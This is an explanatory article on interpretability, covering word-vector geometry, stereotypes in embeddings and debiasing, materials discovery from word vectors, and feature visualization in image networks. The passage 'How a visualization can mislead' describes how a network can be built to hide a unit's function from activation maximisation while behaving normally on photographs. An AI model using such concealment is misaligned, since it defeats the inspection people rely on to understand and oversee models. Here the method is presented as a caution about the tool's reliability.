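The theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues replaces paraphrase with a quantity that can be computed for any two words x and y, PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y). Under their assumptions, this quantity determines the distance between the two words' vectors. "Man", "woman", "king" and "queen" then form a parallelogram only if the quantity is the same for man–woman as for king–queen, it is the same for man–king as for woman–queen, and all four vectors lie in one plane. In word2vec, the quantity correlates with the squared distance between vectors at a little over 0.5, in the predicted direction, which supports the theory but is too weak to make it a precise guide.

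It makes three strict assumptions: the vectors reproduce the PMI table perfectly, every word appears near itself at the same rate, and each neighbour vector is a scaled copy of the word vector. Allen and Hospedales had already raised an objection to Arora's model that also applies to the third assumption. A vector's product with itself cannot be negative, so the PMI table would need to have no negative eigenvalues, but tables from real text do have them. This may matter little in practice, since later experiments that used a single vector for each word as both word and neighbour lost only a few points on analogies.

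Explaining why offsets are parallel takes fewer assumptions than explaining why they are equal. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) argues that offsets become parallel, though not necessarily equal in length, in any training that pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes apart those of random pairs.

### Why the ratios match

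Korchinski and colleagues explain why English should satisfy the ratio condition, which the theories above do not. In their simple model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as "royal" and "female". Each attribute multiplies the probability of every neighbouring word by some factor, independently of the other attributes.

The made-up table above has this form. Being royal multiplies the three figures by 20, 0.5 and 0.8, and being female multiplies them by 0.5, 0.25 and 5. The factor for "female" appears in both "queen" and "woman", so it cancels from their ratio and leaves only the factor for "royal". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each attribute adds a fixed vector to the row of every word that has it. In the model, the compressed vectors solve analogies perfectly once they have about as many numbers as there are attributes.

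The model also explains why analogies still worked after researchers removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". In the model, a language with 12 attributes has 4,096 possible words and nearly 17 million cells in its table. The pairs that differ only in gender fill 4,096 of those cells. Blanking them barely changes the main directions, because thousands of other words carry the same information about gender. Korchinski and colleagues blanked the corresponding cells in a table from Wikipedia and found little loss of accuracy.

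The model simplifies real words by treating each as a list of independent on-or-off attributes. Korchinski and colleagues note that it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. Still, the model may explain why inflections have more regular offsets than facts about the world. Changing "walk" to "walking" affects the neighbouring words in much the same way as changing "talk" to "talking", whereas other countries do not share France's link to Paris.

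### How the directions emerge in training

Which parts of the table survive compression depends on how training proceeds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close approximation of word2vec, in which each word has one vector and a simple polynomial replaces the logarithms in the objective. Training then factorises a slightly different table, with cells

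M = (P(w, c) − P(w)P(c)) / ½(P(w, c) + P(w)P(c))

For pairs that meet about as often as chance predicts, M is nearly equal to PMI. For pairs that never meet, however, PMI is minus infinity while M is only −2. The difference matters a great deal when the vectors are short. Karkada and colleagues compressed each table directly, without any training, to 200 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 10,000, and compared the results on Google's analogy questions:

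| Method | % right |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 |
| The approximation, trained | 65.1 |
| M, compressed directly | 66.3 |
| PMI with negative values set to zero, compressed directly | 50.6 |
| PMI, compressed directly | 8.4 |

Compressing the plain PMI table does badly because the method spends most of its capacity on fitting the extreme values of rare pairs.

When training starts from small random vectors, the model learns the main directions of M one at a time, strongest first. The time it takes to learn each direction depends on its strength, following the same formula that Saxe and colleagues found for canaries and oaks. When the model is trained on Wikipedia, the first three directions correspond to biography, government and geography.

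The offset between "went" and "going" combines a few of these directions that are strong, several of them connected with history or change, with weaker ones that differ from verb to verb. No single direction represents "past tense" or "female". As training adds directions, the part of the offset that all the verbs share grows at first, but later additions are mostly noise. The arithmetic can still work because the extra directions also move words further apart, leaving fewer wrong candidates near the target. This helps explain how the arithmetic can score highly even though individual offsets are far from parallel.

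### How far the data predict the structure

The structure is largely predictable from the counts and the training objective. Compressing M takes about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card and comes within two points of word2vec. The prediction requires knowing the objective, because compressing different tables from the same Wikipedia text can give 8 or 66 per cent.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) predicts how word vectors are arranged from a single regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so April and June occur together about as often as September and November. The paper proves from this that the vectors for the months must form a circle, with smaller ripples whose sizes can be calculated. Years, which do not wrap around, should form an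 open curve. Vectors trained on Wikipedia matched both predictions, and so did the activations of large language models. The circle remained even when the team removed every count of one month near another, because words like "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season.

These predictions came years after the discovery, but the word statistics behind them were older. Researchers had used PMI to compare words since 1990, and the version without negative values since at least 1994. Someone with a large enough text could have found "queen" by doing the arithmetic on rows of PMI values, without any neural network, but Levy and Goldberg knew of nobody who had tried this before them.

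The theory is less complete for larger models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the same approach to models that predict the next word, and again finds concepts among the main directions of the training statistics. The effect of context is harder to explain. "May" can be a month or an auxiliary verb, and when a prompt makes the month meaning clear, the months form a better circle with each successive layer. A fixed table of word pairs cannot account for that change, which Karkada and colleagues leave as an open problem.

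## Stereotypes and scientific knowledge found in word vectors

The counts behind word vectors reflect whatever writers tend to mention together, including stereotypes and scientific findings as well as grammar and capital cities. Google released word2vec on 14 August 2013 with the blog post *Learning the meaning behind words*, in which Mikolov and two colleagues showed the offsets between countries and capitals and wrote that "many more patterns like this arise automatically in training". Google's *word2vec* site also offered ready-made vectors, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of news. These vectors became popular, and anyone who downloaded them could look for further patterns.

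### A gender direction

Subtracting one word vector from another can reveal a gender stereotype. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". Along this difference, "ditzy" and "flighty" were strongly female and "jerk" was strongly male. Schmidt then removed the he–she and man–woman differences from every vector and looked for the closest matches between words on the female side and words on the male side. "Uncle" matched "aunt", as expected, but "genius" matched "goddess" and "surgeon" matched "nurse".

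Working independently, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a similar direction in word vectors that Google had trained on news articles. They had some reason to expect less gender bias there, since professional journalists wrote much of the text. A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender, because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. They therefore took the differences between the vectors in ten pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, and calculated the one direction, a vector g of length one, that accounts for most of the variation among them. The dot product of g and a word's vector measures how strongly the word is associated with one gender.

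The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Ten American crowdworkers judged whether each occupation carried a gender stereotype, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions. The correlation with positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages was higher, at 0.81, so the pattern was not unique to the news text or word2vec.

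In word vectors, "nurse" is closer to female words than to male ones. Counting phrases would not have revealed this association so easily. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers seldom state what readers will assume.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a program to find pairs of fairly similar words whose vectors differ in nearly the same direction as those of "she" and "he". Ten raters judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half considered 72 of the pairs appropriate analogies, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half saw a gender stereotype in 29 (19 per cent), such as "sewing" and "carpentry".

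### Removing the direction

Their remedy has two steps. The first, which they call neutralising, subtracts from each word w the part that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

and then stretches the result back to length one. The program leaves alone words that have a gender by definition, such as "mother". To find these, the team picked 218 words with the help of a dictionary and trained a classifier to extend the list to all 3 million entries, which gave 6,449. The second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. A neutral word such as "babysit" then lies at exactly the same distance from both.

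The raters judged 150 new pairs from the altered vectors and considered 6 per cent stereotyped, down from 19 per cent. The analogy "he is to doctor as she is to what?" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". The score on Microsoft's grammatical analogies stayed at 57 per cent, so the procedure did little damage to the rest of the structure.

### A test borrowed from psychology

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test to word vectors, without using analogies or a gender direction. In the original test, people sort words under time pressure by pressing keys, and they respond faster when they associate the words that share a key. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. The adapted test replaced response speed with the cosine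 similarity between word vectors.

Take two groups of target words, X (say, male names) and Y (female names), and two groups of attribute words, A (career words) and B (family words). The association of one target word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size compares the two groups of targets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

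They used the word lists from the original psychological studies and applied the test to GloVe vectors that its makers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The main results were:

| Targets | Attributes | d, word vectors | d, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.17 |
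| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.42 |

Every association the team tested went in the same direction as in people. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the effect sizes in the two columns can't be compared, because one column describes variation among words and the other describes variation among human response times. A large d also means only that the two groups separate cleanly. If every male name had an s of 0.02 and every female name had an s of −0.02, d would reach its maximum of 2 even though the cosines hardly differed. *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes replacing this single number with a test that has several levels.

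Some of the associations are accurate. A similar score for how strongly each of 50 occupations was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women in 2015. The training objective does not distinguish facts about employment from prejudices about names. Caliskan and colleagues conclude that any system that learns language well enough to use it will also acquire such associations, and they recommend stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable.

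### Analogies that could not come out fair

The most famous evidence of bias in word vectors, which comes from analogy questions, is also the weakest. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the answer is not allowed to be a word from the question. This rules out "doctor" as an answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", though it is arguably the unbiased answer. With this rule, Google's vectors gave "gynecologist", or "nurse" when the question used "he" and "she". Without it, they gave "doctor" for both versions, and "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker" for the analogy in Bolukbasi and colleagues' title.

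However, the example is poor evidence for or against bias in the vectors. Linzen found that without the rule, the arithmetic nearly always returns one of the words in the question, so "doctor" would probably have come out whether or not the vectors were biased.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' search for pairs depends less on the choice of question, but its results change with its settings. They kept only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th. For the doctor question, Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings, "gynecologist" with a vocabulary of 100,000, and "doctors" with a stricter limit on how far apart the two words may be.

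People who interpret the results add their own bias. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The paper's query had accidentally been entered the wrong way round, and the vectors had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". The researchers who ran it had looked through a list of candidate answers and still found one that seemed to confirm the stereotype. Nissim and colleagues nevertheless agree that word vectors encode human biases. Their objection doesn't apply to the ranking of occupations or the association test, since neither relies on analogies.

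### Bias that survives removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, raise a more serious difficulty for the attempt to remove bias. Subtracting one direction changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but leaves most similarities between other words nearly as they were. A made-up example shows how. Let the first of three numbers be the gender direction:

- nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
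- receptionist = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48)
- captain = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

The cosine of "nurse" is 0.87 with "receptionist" and −0.36 with "captain". Setting the first number in each vector to zero and restoring the vectors' original lengths changes these to 0.80 and 0. "Nurse" no longer leans towards either gender, but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

To measure how much gender bias remained, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards male and the 500 that had leaned most towards female in Google's original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They used a clustering program to divide the altered vectors of these 1,000 words into two groups, which matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the removal. They also trained a classifier, a more flexible probe than a weighted sum,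 on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning of 88.9 per cent of them, compared with 98.3 per cent before the removal and 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Another method trains GloVe to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. It did no better overall, with figures of 85.6 per cent for the clusters and 96.5 per cent for the classifier.

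Bolukbasi and colleagues had recognised such indirect bias. In the original vectors "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and their procedure weakened that link, but they had no good measure of the bias that remained. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. Like any probe, their classifier cannot show that a program built on the vectors would use this information, but Gonen and Goldberg think some programs would, such as one that learns to screen résumés from past decisions that favoured men.

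### How long the biases went unnoticed

Schmidt's post, about vectors he had trained himself, appeared in late October 2015, two years and two months after the release of word2vec. Bolukbasi and colleagues posted their paper in July 2016, almost three years after the release. Google's site gives no date for the news vectors, so the delay for those may be a little shorter. The first version of the association-test paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, is dated 25 August 2016, three years after word2vec and about two after GloVe.

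Researchers could have found the gender stereotypes earlier. The standard analogy questions already included male and female words, so researchers had been computing gender offsets from the start. But they used the questions to score the vectors, so they asked only those with an agreed answer, such as "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that hundreds or thousands of papers on word vectors had appeared without recognising how sexist the vectors were.

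Later tests still depended on someone suspecting a particular bias. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who might not think to check Indian surnames for caste prejudice. The paper presents an algorithm that searches for biased associations without a preset list of biases to test. Crowdworkers found the results largely consistent with human stereotypes.

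### Ranking materials nobody had tested

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. They kept the 1.5 million that a classifier labeled as relevant to inorganic materials and trained skip-gram vectors of 200 numbers on them. They treated chemical formulas as ordinary words, yet the vectors grouped the elements much as the periodic table does. The five materials closest to LiCoO₂, which is used in lithium-ion batteries, were all the same kind of battery material.

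Tshitoyan and colleagues had tuned the training on about 30,000 analogies, half of them from materials science, so they were aiming for some chemical structure. They had not tuned it to place certain materials' vectors close to "thermoelectric", the word for materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Some of these materials never appeared in an abstract with that word or related terms, and the team treated these cases as predictions.

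They ranked each material by the product of its neighbour vector and the word vector for "thermoelectric". This product estimates the pair's PMI, less a constant, so the ranking in effect fills in empty cells of the table. The estimate is based on words that occur with both the material and "thermoelectric". CsAgGa₂Se₄, for instance, ranked third because abstracts link it to "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also occur in work on thermoelectrics.

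The team had quantum-mechanical calculations of the power factor, a measure of thermoelectric performance, for 7,663 unstudied candidates. The ten highest-ranked candidates averaged 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The ranking also had a correlation of 0.59 with laboratory measurements of 83 materials, compared with 0.31 for the calculations. That comparison is weaker evidence that the ranking could predict unknown results, because scientists had already measured those 83 materials and the abstracts may have reflected their findings.

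To guard against this, Tshitoyan and colleagues tested their method on older papers. They built 18 sets of abstracts, each ending before a different year from 2001 to 2018, trained new vectors on each set and listed the 50 best candidates. They then checked which of these later appeared in the literature as thermoelectrics. Within five years, a listed material was on average eight times as likely to have been studied as one drawn at random from the unstudied materials. It was three times as likely when compared only with unstudied materials that had a calculated band gap, which is a fairer baseline because most thermoelectrics need a band gap.

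The top five candidates from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which turned out, in a 2012 paper, to be one of the best thermoelectrics known. Two others received favourable reports about eight or nine years after they would first have entered the top five. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. The researchers also searched by hand for studies of the first 150 predictions from the full collection. They found that 48 (32 per cent) had already been studied as thermoelectrics in papers outside the collection.

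Most of these hits show only that scientists later studied a material, not that it works well. Scientists choose what to study partly by reading the same literature, so the vectors may be predicting those choices as much as the materials' properties. The calculated power factors suggest that the ranking also picks out good materials, but the team did not make or measure any of its candidates.

The paper appeared in July 2019. The word2vec method had been available for almost six years, but the vectors were new. Vectors trained on all of Wikipedia, about ten times as much text, did substantially worse on the materials analogies.

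*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026), a review, calls the study by Tshitoyan and colleagues the defining demonstration that vectors learned from unlabelled text can reveal links no paper states. It also describes a successor trained on half a million polymer papers. Other researchers moved to language models whose vectors change with context, as Tshitoyan and colleagues had suggested. They did so partly because word2vec cannot distinguish "is thermoelectric" from "is not thermoelectric". *Leveraging Language Representation for Material Recommendation, Ranking, and Exploration* (2023) used such context-dependent vectors to rank materials, with thermoelectrics among its test data. *Semantic Embeddings of Chemical Elements for Enhanced Materials Inference and Discovery* (2025) takes vectors for the elements from a model trained on scientific literature and uses them as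 inputs to predict alloy properties.

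## How researchers see what a unit in an image network responds to

A unit in an image network is harder to inspect than a word vector, which researchers can interpret by listing the words nearest to it. The network's input is a photograph made up of tens of thousands of numbers or more. Above the first layer, a unit's weights connect it only to other unlabeled units, so reading the weights, as Hinton did for the family trees, reveals little. Researchers instead look for pictures that strongly activate the unit. They can pick these from a collection, trace an activation back to the pixels that caused it, or construct a new picture.

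### Faces and cats in unlabelled video

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) also checked units' responses against image labels. The team, from Google and Stanford, wanted to know whether a face detector could form in a network trained without labels. They took one frame, 200 pixels square, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained the network to reconstruct each frame from its hidden units while keeping few groups of those units active at once. The network had a billion adjustable weights, compared with around 10 million in other large networks at the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

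The team then ran 37,000 test images through the network. About a third showed faces, and the rest came at random from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by content. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and counted how often "above the threshold" matched "face". They repeated the procedure for cat faces and human bodies, with these results for the best unit:

| Method | Faces, % right | Cat faces, % right | Human bodies, % right |
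|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Best unit before training | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74 | 68 | 68 |
| Best unit after training | 82 | 75 | 77 |

The face unit still misclassified nearly one image in five, and the cat unit was only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no". The scores are also slightly too high, because the team chose the best unit and threshold on the same images they used for scoring, but the untrained units and the templates had the same advantage and did worse. A further control gives better evidence that the face unit came from the data. The team removed every frame in which a standard program found a face and retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent, slightly below that of the best template.

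Le and colleagues set out to find a face unit, and they also tested for cat and body units because cats and bodies are common on YouTube. The network learned these detectors without anyone specifying them, and the team called the face unit's accuracy surprising.

As a check, they looked at the 48 test images that activated the face unit most. A list like this doesn't show which part of each image the unit responds to.

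### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, filled that gap for convolutional networks, the most common kind of image network. Each unit in these networks receives input from a small patch of the layer below, and the same set of weights, called a filter, applies at every position. The units that share a filter form a channel, a grid of activations that records where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers often treat a whole channel as one unit. After filtering, the network sets negative values to zero (rectification), and in some layers it then keeps only the largest value in each small region (max-pooling).

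Their *deconvolutional network* runs these operations in reverse:

1. Run a photograph through the network. At each pooling step, record which position held the largest value.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back in its recorded position, with zeros around it. If a region held 1, 7, 3 and 2, the value returns to where the 7 was.
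4. Set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread each value over the patch it came from.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes and projected the nine strongest activations of each channel they examined. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and the third to text and to textures such as mesh. The fourth had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for whole objects such as keyboards. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common and would probably not have revealed on their own what it responded to, but the projections all showed the grass in the background.

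The projections also revealed flaws in the design that had set the ImageNet record in 2012. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and spaced them more closely, and the network classified images more accurately. They also checked the projections by covering parts of photographs with a grey square. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the region its projection had picked out.

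Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that using a deconvolutional network is almost the same as using back-propagation to measure each pixel's effect on the activation. The two differ only at rectification, where back-propagation blocks the signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass, and the deconvolutional network blocks it if the backward signal is negative.

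The method also relies on the positions recorded during max-pooling. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that it does not always work well in networks without max-pooling, and proposes a modified version for them. Because the positions come from a particular photograph, each projection resembles a piece of that photograph. Each projection explains only one activation and does not show what else would excite the unit.

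### Constructing an image from noise

*Activation maximisation*, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced in 2009, needs no photographs. It searches for

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, and R(x) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. A program starts from a blank or random image, then repeatedly uses back-propagation to find how each pixel affects the activation and changes every pixel slightly to raise it.

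Without the penalty, this produces noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognizable, partly because an image has so many pixels. An image 227 pixels square in three colours consists of 154,587 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that changing any one of them by a single brightness level moves the activation by 0.01. Changing them all by one level, each in the direction that increases the activation, raises it by about 1,546, although nobody would notice the difference in the image. Photographs hardly ever contain such coordinated changes, so training does not teach the network to ignore them. Pooling worsens the noise by adding checkerboard patterns to the signal that reaches the pixels.

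Progress after 2009 came mostly from better penalties. Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme values, and applied the method to the output units of a network trained on ImageNet. They maximised a class's raw score rather than its probability, because a program can raise the probability of "goose" by lowering the scores of the other classes. The resulting images were recognisable, though a single image often mixed several views of the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, also aimed for natural-looking images and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels.

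In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) changed an image in steps to increase a unit's activation, and cleaned the image up slightly after each step. They shrank all the pixel values, blurred the image, and set to zero any pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. Each treatment helped somewhat on its own. After trying 300 random combinations of settings, they kept four that gave different but recognisable styles.

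Yosinski and colleagues found a face detector in a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, none of which is "face". One channel in the fifth layer responded to human, cat and lion faces. They confirmed this by moving in front of a webcam while watching the channel's activations. The channel kept responding as the face changed in size, pose and lighting. They explain that faces are useful partial evidence for the classes the network was trained to name. Hinton's nationality unit formed for much the same reason. Yosinski and colleagues had expected information to be spread over many channels and were surprised to find so much of it in single ones.

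The webcam also showed that a channel's top images can leave out some of what it responds to. The nine photographs that activated one channel most strongly all showed dog faces, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Traces of the flowers appeared in the channel's synthetic images but not in its top nine photographs.

### Dumbbells with arms, and DeepDream

In June 2015, three Google engineers, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, described a similar method in *Inceptionism*. They turned random noise into recognisable images of bananas by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. When they generated images of dumbbells, the images also included muscular arms. They suggested that the training photographs might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

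The dumbbell images are good evidence that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell". Finding out whether the network would fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor would require testing it with photographs. The images drew attention to a fault that could easily go unnoticed in an accuracy score, since test photographs from the same source would probably contain arms too.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from an ordinary photograph and strengthened whatever a whole layer already detected in it. The program increases the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations, so the most active units gain most. If part of a cloud slightly excites the units that respond to birds, the program makes the cloud more birdlike, which excites them further, until a detailed bird appears. Strengthening lower layers adds strokes and ornaments, while strengthening higher layers adds whole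 objects. One network filled its pictures with animals because most of its training images showed animals. Google released the code as DeepDream, which grew into a small art movement, according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018).

### Feature visualization in 2017

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, combined these techniques and published images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a Google network trained on ImageNet. Two changes made the images much clearer. First, before each step, their program randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent and turned it by up to 5 degrees. This removed fine noise that depends on exact pixel positions but kept features such as eyes and wheels. Second, the program treated the image as a sum of waves of different widths and adjusted the strength of each wave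 instead of each pixel. The waves were scaled so that the process did not favour fine patterns over coarse ones.

Researchers also made several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. This helped correct a misreading of one channel, whose single best image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images with no eyes and images with upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

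Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the term that rewards differences can introduce irrelevant details, and that some units, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, represent no single idea. They also noted that a weak penalty lets noise through, while a strong one gives realistic pictures whose details may come from the penalty rather than the unit. The second problem is worst when the penalty comes from another network trained to generate realistic images. A few months later, Olah and Satyanarayan added that the images had not shown how the units connect to what the network does in practice.

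### Whether synthetic images help people predict a unit

Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images have an advantage over photographs because they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. For example, photographs of dog faces nearly always contain dog eyes, so they cannot easily show which of the two a unit detects. If synthetic images explain a unit better, people who study them should predict its responses better than people who study photographs.

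Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well example images help people predict what excites a channel in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant studied nine images that strongly excite a channel and nine that produce very low activation, then saw two new photographs, one of each kind, and had to pick the one that excites the channel. With synthetic images made by Olah and colleagues' method, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs from ImageNet, which the team had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

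In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay participants, and channels the researchers had picked for their clear images were not significantly easier than random ones. With only one image per unit, as in many articles, scores fell to 73 per cent for a photograph and 64 per cent for a synthetic image.

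The comparison may have unfairly favored photographs, since participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not test the claim about causes, because a participant could succeed by matching overall appearance without knowing which part of the picture mattered.

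The same group therefore designed a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took photographs that strongly excite a unit, made two copies of each, and covered a different part of each copy with a square patch. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. They scored 67 per cent with synthetic reference images, between 66 and 67 per cent with photographs or other alternatives, such as a mixture of both, and 60 per cent without any reference images.

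The references therefore added about seven points, and the synthetic ones did not help significantly more than the others. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. However, the test may have been too coarse to reveal the precision claimed for synthetic images, because a square of fixed size cannot cover just an eye and leave the rest of the face visible.

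Both experiments used GoogLeNet, for which researchers had tuned the synthetic method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 crowdworkers. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where they compared the two. The advantage was smaller in a network trained to resist small misleading changes to its input. Newer and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

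Photographs helped people less when the task was harder. In the original experiment, people compared the photographs that activate a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the top and bottom 1% of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. Learning what a unit's most extreme responses look like hardly helped participants with the slightly less extreme ones. Most of a unit's activations in normal use are less extreme still.

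### How a visualization can mislead

These experiments used images that had not been manipulated to hide what a unit does. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite a 2023 demonstration that feature visualizations may mislead. A synthetic image differs from any photograph in ways that a network can detect, so someone who wanted to hide a unit's function could add a few units that recognise synthetic images and make the original unit respond to some harmless pattern instead. The network would still treat photographs exactly as before, but anyone who ran activation maximisation on the original unit would see only the harmless pattern.

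Ordinary training has no reason to produce such a trap, but a network can process synthetic images differently from photographs without anyone intending it, as the meaningless noise from unpenalised searches shows. In the method's defence, Olah and colleagues never proposed relying on synthetic images alone. They compared these images with photographs, as with the dog fur, and wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

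Many researchers show photographs and synthetic images side by side, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues still described the two as the best and most widely used methods for explaining single units. Researchers had no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for vision transformers, a newer design that does not rely on convolution. The experiments suggest starting with photographs, including some that excite the unit only moderately, and using synthetic images to come up with ideas to test. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their participants' answers so that others could develop programs to predict how well people will understand a unit.

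## Object detectors in networks trained only to name scenes

A network learns to name scenes from photographs that each have a single label, such as "bedroom", with no labels for the beds, lamps or windows in them. In *Object detectors emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found that such a network still learns units that respond to these objects, and investigated why it learns some objects and not others.

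"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" compared two networks of the same design, AlexNet, which had set the ImageNet record in 2012. One was trained to name 1,000 kinds of object using 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The other was trained to name 205 kinds of scene using 2.4 million photographs from Places, a collection compiled at MIT. On new photographs, the object network's first answer was right 57.4 per cent of the time and the scene network's 50.0 per cent.

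The team ran about 200,000 pictures through both networks, roughly half showing objects and half showing scenes. In the early layers, the two networks responded most strongly to similar pictures. In the last hidden layer, 78 of the 100 pictures that drew the strongest responses from the object network were object pictures from ImageNet, compared with 24 of 100 for the scene network.

### Taking pictures apart

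Zhou and colleagues tested what the scene network relies on by removing segments, one at a time, from photographs it named correctly. At each step they removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct scene's score least, and they stopped when the network gave a wrong answer. The remaining image contained roughly the minimum needed for the network to name the scene correctly.

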